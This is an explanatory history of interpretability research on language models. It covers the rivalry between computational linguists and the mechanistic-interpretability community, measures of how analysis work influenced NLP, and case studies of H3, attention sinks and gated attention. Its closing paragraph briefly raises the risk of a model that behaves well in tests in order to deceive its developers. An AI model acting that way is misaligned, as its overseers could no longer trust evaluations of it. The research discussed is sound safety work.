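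## Two research communities and their accounts of the history

Computational linguists did most of the studies of BERT's attention heads and hidden states. Most of the work on circuits and sparse features came from people who had entered the field through computer vision or AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. For several years the two groups studied the same kind of model without reading much of each other's work, and they still give different accounts of the field's history.

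In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace how the two groups formed. They assign researchers to a group by background and professional contacts, because the groups' methods overlap too much to tell the groups apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older group. Wiegreffe co-wrote "Attention is not not Explanation", and Saphra contributed to the group's first workshop.

### A workshop and a conference track

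Computational linguists who analysed neural networks had struggled to find an audience. In October 2018, Tal Linzen, who had led the 2016 study of subject–verb agreement, and two colleagues organised BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of neural networks for natural language processing (NLP). Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) that it drew 75 submissions and that more than 600 people at the main conference signed up. In the preface to the proceedings, the three wrote that they had expected fewer submissions. The programme had room for eight talks and 47 posters.

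Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the prize for best paper. They trained probes to predict from a language model's hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When a probe was wrong, they adjusted the hidden state to make the probe more likely to be right, and the model's own predictions improved. The older group was therefore running causal tests by 2018, though most work at the workshop was descriptive.

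Two of the papers examined the encoder of the transformer, which was then 16 months old. Alishahi and colleagues remarked that little was known about why it performed so well. Google released BERT in the same month as the workshop, so this group had formed before BERT's success. Saphra and Wiegreffe note, however, that the group grew as transformers took over the field and more people wanted to know how they worked.

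ACL, the main annual conference in computational linguistics, added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" in 2020. According to ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), the track was one of four new ones, and the organisers considered understanding the best models critical as researchers pushed for higher performance. Yoav Goldberg, who had worked out with Omer Levy what word2vec computes, chaired the track. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) list 95 submissions to the track, of which the conference accepted 29, or 30.5 percent. The conference as a whole accepted 25.2 percent of submissions, excluding those withdrawn or rejected without review.

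### From vision models to language models

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the articles on image networks that he and other OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. In computer vision at the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, and several studies had cast doubt on them. Olah later recalled that a senior colleague at Google, put off by these maps, had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look at his own work, which tried to find out how a network's weights implement algorithms.

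The name suited work on computer vision better than work on language. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, computational linguists had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods. They mainly used probes, attention maps, the geometry of vectors and tests of single units, all of which the newer group uses today. When Olah and others at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already studying the insides of networks.

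The newcomers also had a different culture. Many came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They had often taken up the work because of arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, because the findings might help others build more dangerous systems. Many computational linguists did not know that this community existed, and its members may have assumed that the linguists were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

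### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic" originally referred to causal mechanisms. In a causal model, a mechanism is a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people now use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network (the narrow technical definition)
- any research on a network's internals, such as its weights or hidden states (the broad technical definition)
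- any research by the newer community (the narrow cultural definition)
- any research on interpreting AI models, especially language models (the broad cultural definition)

The definitions classify the same work differently:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a language model's errors in verb agreement | No | No | No | Yes |
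| Structural probe for syntax trees | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amnesic probing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logit lens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want an even narrower definition than the first, one that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet this definition, because they do not account for how the model detects that the text is repeating or how it turns the copied token into a prediction.

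The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" widened in stages. Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits gave the first explicit definition, which compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Reverse-engineering a network requires inspecting its internals, and many researchers came to call any such inspection mechanistic. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading member of the newer community, avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. The newer community has since taken up gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, although Olah coined the term to set his work apart from them.

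Computational linguists then began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to funding and student interest. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked incoming doctoral students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named it. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that he still did not fully understand the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability, and that it seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

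### A long line or a new start

Barez and colleagues describe a continuous history that goes back past Hinton and Elman to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 study of what certain networks can and cannot compute. Saphra and Wiegreffe cover a shorter period but also see continuity: the circuits approach was new to computer vision, they say, but for language models it directly continued existing work. They argue that current researchers often reinvent the older group's methods, rediscover its findings and repeat its debates, such as whether a correlation between a hidden state and a property proves anything about cause.

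Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others, presents the field as a new start in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that for decades the conventional wisdom held neural networks to be inscrutable black boxes, and he calls Olah one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding them. In his account, researchers in an early era, from 2014 to 2020, studied vision models and found, for example, a unit that detects cars from the wheels beneath them. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language, developed the basic mathematics and soon found mechanisms for copying and for matching patterns. His main text goes straight from vision models to this work, without mentioning probes or the studies of BERT. Amodei says that he cannot do justice to the full story and that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has influenced his view of it.

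*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, gives an academic version of the same account. It compares earlier interpretability research to behaviourism, which treated the mind as a black box. According to the review, most earlier methods related inputs to outputs or attributed an output to parts of the input, and the field is only now turning to models' internal mechanics.

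That description fits saliency maps but not the work on language models, since computational linguists had been probing hidden states since 2016 and removed attention heads in 2019. The account that traces one long line of research also has a weakness, because similar work is not always connected. Barez and colleagues include the early studies "from today's perspective", and write that people long treated research on vision and on language as separate lines. Sparse autoencoders descend from older research on sparse coding, but the similarity between circuits and the automata of the 1990s does not show that one led to the other.

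A third account, the blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, divides the newer community's history into two "waves." The post, based on a talk at Google DeepMind, argues that the field already has what Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared framework for research. It places both waves within that paradigm and argues that the second has recently entered a crisis.

### Probing and activation patching as test cases

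The quarrel became public in 2023, when the newer community began to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, who had probed translation systems in 2017, wrote on social media that one new paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The researcher Michael Saxon partly blamed computational linguistics' rules on sharing papers before review, which he said had driven young researchers to other conferences.

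The older group clearly used probing first. The first probes of word vectors date from 2015, and by the first BlackboxNLP workshop the method already had four names: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding. The linear probes from the newer community that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite date from 2023 and 2024. By then, researchers had also published the main objections to probing, including those based on good scores from untrained networks (2018) and on control tasks (2019). Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of these objections apply to the newer probes as well. Giulianelli and colleagues had also used a probe to change a hidden state in 2018, before the newer community did.

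These dates show who used probing first, but not that the newer researchers believed they had invented it. It is harder to tell whether sparse autoencoders were new. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat them as probes that learn without labels, and point out that computational linguists had worked on sparse representations of words since at least 2018. But sparse autoencoders can find properties that nobody thought to label, which ordinary probes cannot.

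Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another, as in the Paris and Rome example. Nanda's 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper published that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues on locating and editing facts in GPT models. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this, pointing out that the technique was already in use in 2020. That year, Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in language models, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger's paper appeared at the 2020 BlackboxNLP workshop.

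This looks more like a wrong citation than a rediscovery. Nanda did not claim the technique for his own community, and he classified Meng's paper as outside mechanistic interpretability. Belinkov co-authored both Vig's paper and Meng's, so there was at least one direct link between the earlier use and the one Nanda knew about.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the newer community's main reply, that its detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into what models do. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. They write that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier descriptions of single heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and that the newer community more often backs up its attention maps with causal tests. Some people on the forums also answered that two groups can usefully study the same idea under different names.

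The reply is convincing for transformer circuits, which the studies of BERT's heads had not traced. But Giles and colleagues had already tried to recover a whole computation in 1992, using far smaller networks and much simpler tasks.

### Whether the groups have merged

The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023 invited members of the newer community to a panel on the divide. At the panel, Nanda conceded that his colleagues were submitting more work to general machine learning conferences but not to venues that specialise in interpreting language models. ACL has since dropped the preprint rules that had discouraged them from submitting. In 2024, Nanda and Geiger were among the organisers of a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

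Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless thought in 2024 that the two groups were deeply divided despite sharing a name, and that they still duplicated each other's research as a result. The older group was more interested in linguistics and automata theory, and the newer one in circuits and in how models change during training. They also warned that the newer group might lose funding and researchers, since some in AI safety doubt that interpretability will reduce the risks they worry about.

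Later surveys have authors from both groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as academics such as Geiger. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has Saphra among its authors, along with Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, and a researcher affiliated with both MIT and Anthropic. One of its senior advisers is Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2003 language model paper, the 2014 paper on attention in translation and the 2016 paper on linear probes.

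Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities have "increasingly converged" under the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Unboxing the Black Box* reported in November 2025 that academics had not broadly adopted the term. Both may be right, because a joint survey shows that some prominent researchers work together but gives little evidence of which name most academics use, or whether a typical researcher has read both literatures.

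## What model builders took from the analysis

The designers of word2vec used the analogy test to choose between networks, so a finding about word vectors guided the building of a model. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used citations and a survey to measure how far analysis work has influenced the rest of natural language processing (NLP).

### Citations to analysis papers

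They started with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. Of these, 477 belonged to the track for interpretability and analysis. They then added every paper that cited, or was cited by, any of the 9,248, which gave a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. For papers from elsewhere, they used a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. In a check of 556 papers, every paper it labelled as analysis was correct, but it found only 42 percent of the analysis papers, so the counts of analysis papers are probably too low.

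Researchers in other areas often cite analysis papers. A random analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Among conference papers whose track was known, 63 percent of the citations to analysis papers came from outside the analysis track. Analysis papers made up 11.2 percent of the references in the track on large language models, but only 1.3 percent in the track on sentiment analysis.

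Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most cited papers outside the analysis track, most of which introduced a popular model, method or data set. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, labels some citations as highly influential. By this measure, analysis work had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 papers. The researchers concluded that the most influential work acknowledges findings from analysis but is probably not driven by them.

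They found that analysis had more influence on less famous papers. Of 456 papers outside the field that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited analysis papers, over a third proposed new methods. For instance, many papers that propose new ways of prompting a model with examples cite a study of which features of the examples matter, and many that propose methods for reducing bias cite data sets that test models for stereotypes.

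The study defines analysis broadly, as these examples also show. It counts any work that aims at a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour or inner workings, including tests for stereotypes, which can work without examining hidden states. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how influential research on word vectors and attention heads in particular has been.

### What researchers reported

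The survey ran from March to June 2024 and received 138 responses, 61 percent of them from people who did not work on analysis. Only nine people answered that analysis did not affect their work. The others could choose several effects:

| Effect of analysis research | Respondents who work on it | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
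| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without analysis, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on analysis or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may know the field better, or that outsiders may see only its best papers.

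In the survey, 72 percent of respondents called analysis very important for work on bias, and 63 percent said the same for work on reasoning. For engineering large language models, 31 percent called it unimportant, the highest share for any of the survey's five areas.

### What citations cannot show

A citation does not show whether a finding led to a design or the designers added it afterwards to explain why the design worked. Researchers cite the best-known analysis papers mostly as background. An engineer who uses an idea without publishing anything leaves no citation.

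The network also started from only two conferences, so its starting points did not include papers from machine learning conferences or the BlackboxNLP workshop, or the blogs and forums where much of the work on circuits first appeared. The survey has a similar gap, since 41 percent of respondents were doctoral students and only one was a practitioner who did not do research. Mosbach and colleagues therefore consider their results more informative about research than about industry. Finding out whether analysis shaped a particular model requires reading how its designers arrived at it.

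### H3 and the recall tasks

The clearest case of borrowing is H3, a network layer that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* in December 2022, nine months after Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads. It is a state space model, a kind of recurrent network that updates its state x from each input u by

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

State space models need only slightly more than twice the computation when a text doubles in length, while attention needs about four times as much. But these models predicted text less well than transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

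They tested small two-layer models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears twice, and the model must recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2".

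| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated state spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

S4D and gated state spaces were existing state space models. From their failures, Fu and colleagues inferred that these models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. They designed H3 to supply both. It computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, as attention does, and combines them as

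output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

The shift moves each key one position later, and the memory keeps a running record of what it receives. In this invented example, one unit of the layer looks up the number that followed "a":

| Token | Key | Shifted key | Value | Shifted key × value | Memory | Query | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
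| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The shift does the job of the previous-token head in a transformer's induction circuit.

Fu and colleagues then trained models with 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated state spaces | 24.0 |
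| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated state spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, which is good evidence that a diagnosis based on induction heads led to a better design. But the comparison replaces a whole layer at once, so it does not prove that recall alone made the difference.

Fu and colleagues found their best model by trial. It kept two ordinary attention layers, and they were surprised that this mixture beat the transformer. With those layers in place, H3 was only 0.2 better than gated state spaces, perhaps because the attention layers already provided the recall. The larger models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, also kept two attention layers. Without attention layers, a small H3 model averaged 40.4 percent on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, compared with 53.9 percent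 for the mixture and 50.8 percent for a transformer of the same size.

H3 also drew on work outside the study of induction heads. The H3 paper credits the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, written before the transformer. H3's multiplications come from linear attention, an approximation to ordinary attention that needs less computation. Later work weakened the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but the tasks had still exposed a weakness in the older models.

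### Attention sinks

In the second case, engineers discovered something about attention while trying to repair a failure. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, this store outgrows the available memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that an obvious remedy, keeping only the most recent tokens, made models break down as soon as they lost the first few tokens of the text.

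To find the cause, they plotted the attention weights in every layer of Meta's Llama 2. After the first two layers, the heads gave much of their weight to the first token, whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation was much the same as Clark and colleagues' account of BERT's separator token: a head has to put its weight somewhere, even when no token is relevant. The first tokens suit this purpose because every later position can attend to them.

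The same arithmetic explains the breakdown. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and three recent tokens scores of 1, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.958, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.006, so the head passes on very little about the recent tokens. If the program deletes the first token, the other three weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Each is about 24 times as large as before, so later layers receive an input unlike anything in training.

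The first tokens could matter because of their meaning or because of their position. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing the first four with line breaks, and measured how well a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

This causal test showed that the first tokens mattered because of their position. It immediately gave the researchers a method, which was to keep the first four tokens and delete the oldest of the others. With it, models with up to 70 billion parameters processed four million tokens without breaking down, up to 22.2 times faster than if they had recomputed the recent tokens at every step. The method does not help a model remember the deleted text.

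Xiao and colleagues settled on four initial tokens by testing different numbers. A smaller Llama 2 reached a perplexity of 11.88 with one initial token, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. For three other models, one token worked about as well as four. The researchers suspected that models use several sinks when their training texts have no consistent first token. When they trained a small model with the same learned token at the start of every text, it needed only that token as a sink.

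Xiao and colleagues do not cite Clark and colleagues' 2019 study, although the two explanations are similar. They credit work on quantization, which compresses models by storing their numbers less precisely, with similar observations. They may have learned of the earlier finding indirectly, but nothing in their paper suggests that it led them to their method. They did take the habit of plotting attention weights from analysis research. They report that several widely used programs for running language models, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, have adopted their method.

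### Gated attention

By 2025, researchers had a common explanation of sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, credit the explanation to Xiao and colleagues and to two 2024 papers, one from a group led by Sun and one from a group led by Gu. Qiu and colleagues also found a change to the transformer that almost eliminates sinks.

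The change is a gate, like those in the LSTM networks of 1997. It multiplies a vector Y by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current hidden state X with a learned matrix W:

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

If a head's output is (2.54, 6.74) and both gates are 0.02, the head passes on only (0.05, 0.13). The gates therefore let the head contribute almost nothing without having to put its attention weight on a sink.

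This looks like a remedy designed from the explanation, but the paper describes a different route. Qiu and colleagues had examined an earlier design in which gates chose between several versions of an attention head. Most of the benefit remained when there was only one version to choose, so the gate itself seemed useful. They then compared more than 30 variants, placing gates at five points in the attention layer. These are some of the results for a model with 15 billion parameters, of which it uses about 2.5 billion for each token:

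| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 16 more query heads per layer | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Gates on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gates on the values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| One gate for each head's output | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| One gate for each number in the output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |

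Gates on the output also made training more stable. In one comparison, a model without gates failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated model trained at that rate and predicted text better than either model did at a lower one.

The paper reports the effect on sinks as a finding, not as an aim of the design. The first token received an average of 46.7 percent of attention without a gate and 4.8 percent with one. This practical change to the model thus supports the explanation that sinks let heads pass on nothing, because heads used sinks far less once the gate gave them another way to do so.

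Qiu and colleagues used analysis to explain why the gate helps. Without the gate, the value and output matrices multiply into a single linear step, which Elhage and colleagues had called the output–value circuit. A gate between the two makes the step nonlinear, so it can represent more.

### The transformer and its scaling

H3 and gated attention were attempts to improve or replace the transformer. There is less evidence that analysis contributed to the transformer itself. Its designers took attention from translation systems, where Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced it because of a hypothesis about fixed-length vectors. That hypothesis came from poor translations of long sentences, not from inspecting the vectors.

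"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) justifies using several attention heads with an argument about averaging and a comparison of translation scores. It does not base the choice on a study of what trained networks had learned, though the designers may have known more than they published.

The essay *You Could've Invented Transformers* goes further, attributing the discovery to "a huge amount of trial-and-error". This is an outsider's opinion, and the essay doesn't document the trials. It proposes teaching the transformer through an invented history in which each step fixes a weakness of the previous model, and argues that people now understand transformers well enough to write such a history. It concedes that even a student taught this way would have no obvious reason to expect induction heads.

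OpenAI released GPT-3 more than a year before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, so their account of how transformers learn from context cannot have influenced the company's decision to train such a large model.

### The dispute over practical influence

Critics of analysis research argue that it rarely produces findings people can act on, especially for improving models. Some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey agreed, often saying that good models need only scale and performance. Supporters of the research made the same complaint. When asked what the field lacked, a quarter of those who answered named a unified picture. The next most common answers were practical usefulness, improvements to models, and findings that others could act on. A tenth said that researchers don't agree on which methods are reliable.

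Mosbach and colleagues reply that the new methods they found are counterexamples to the claim that analysis never leads to better models. H3 is a stronger counterexample because its designers explain which finding they used and how. None of these examples shows that analysis changed the most widely used models.

Other respondents rejected the standard itself. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science", and another objected that the wider AI field had defined usefulness too narrowly, as performance. On this view, an accurate account of how a model works is a result even if nobody builds anything with it.

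Safety researchers want to use this analysis to detect and control dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that behaves well in tests to deceive its developers.
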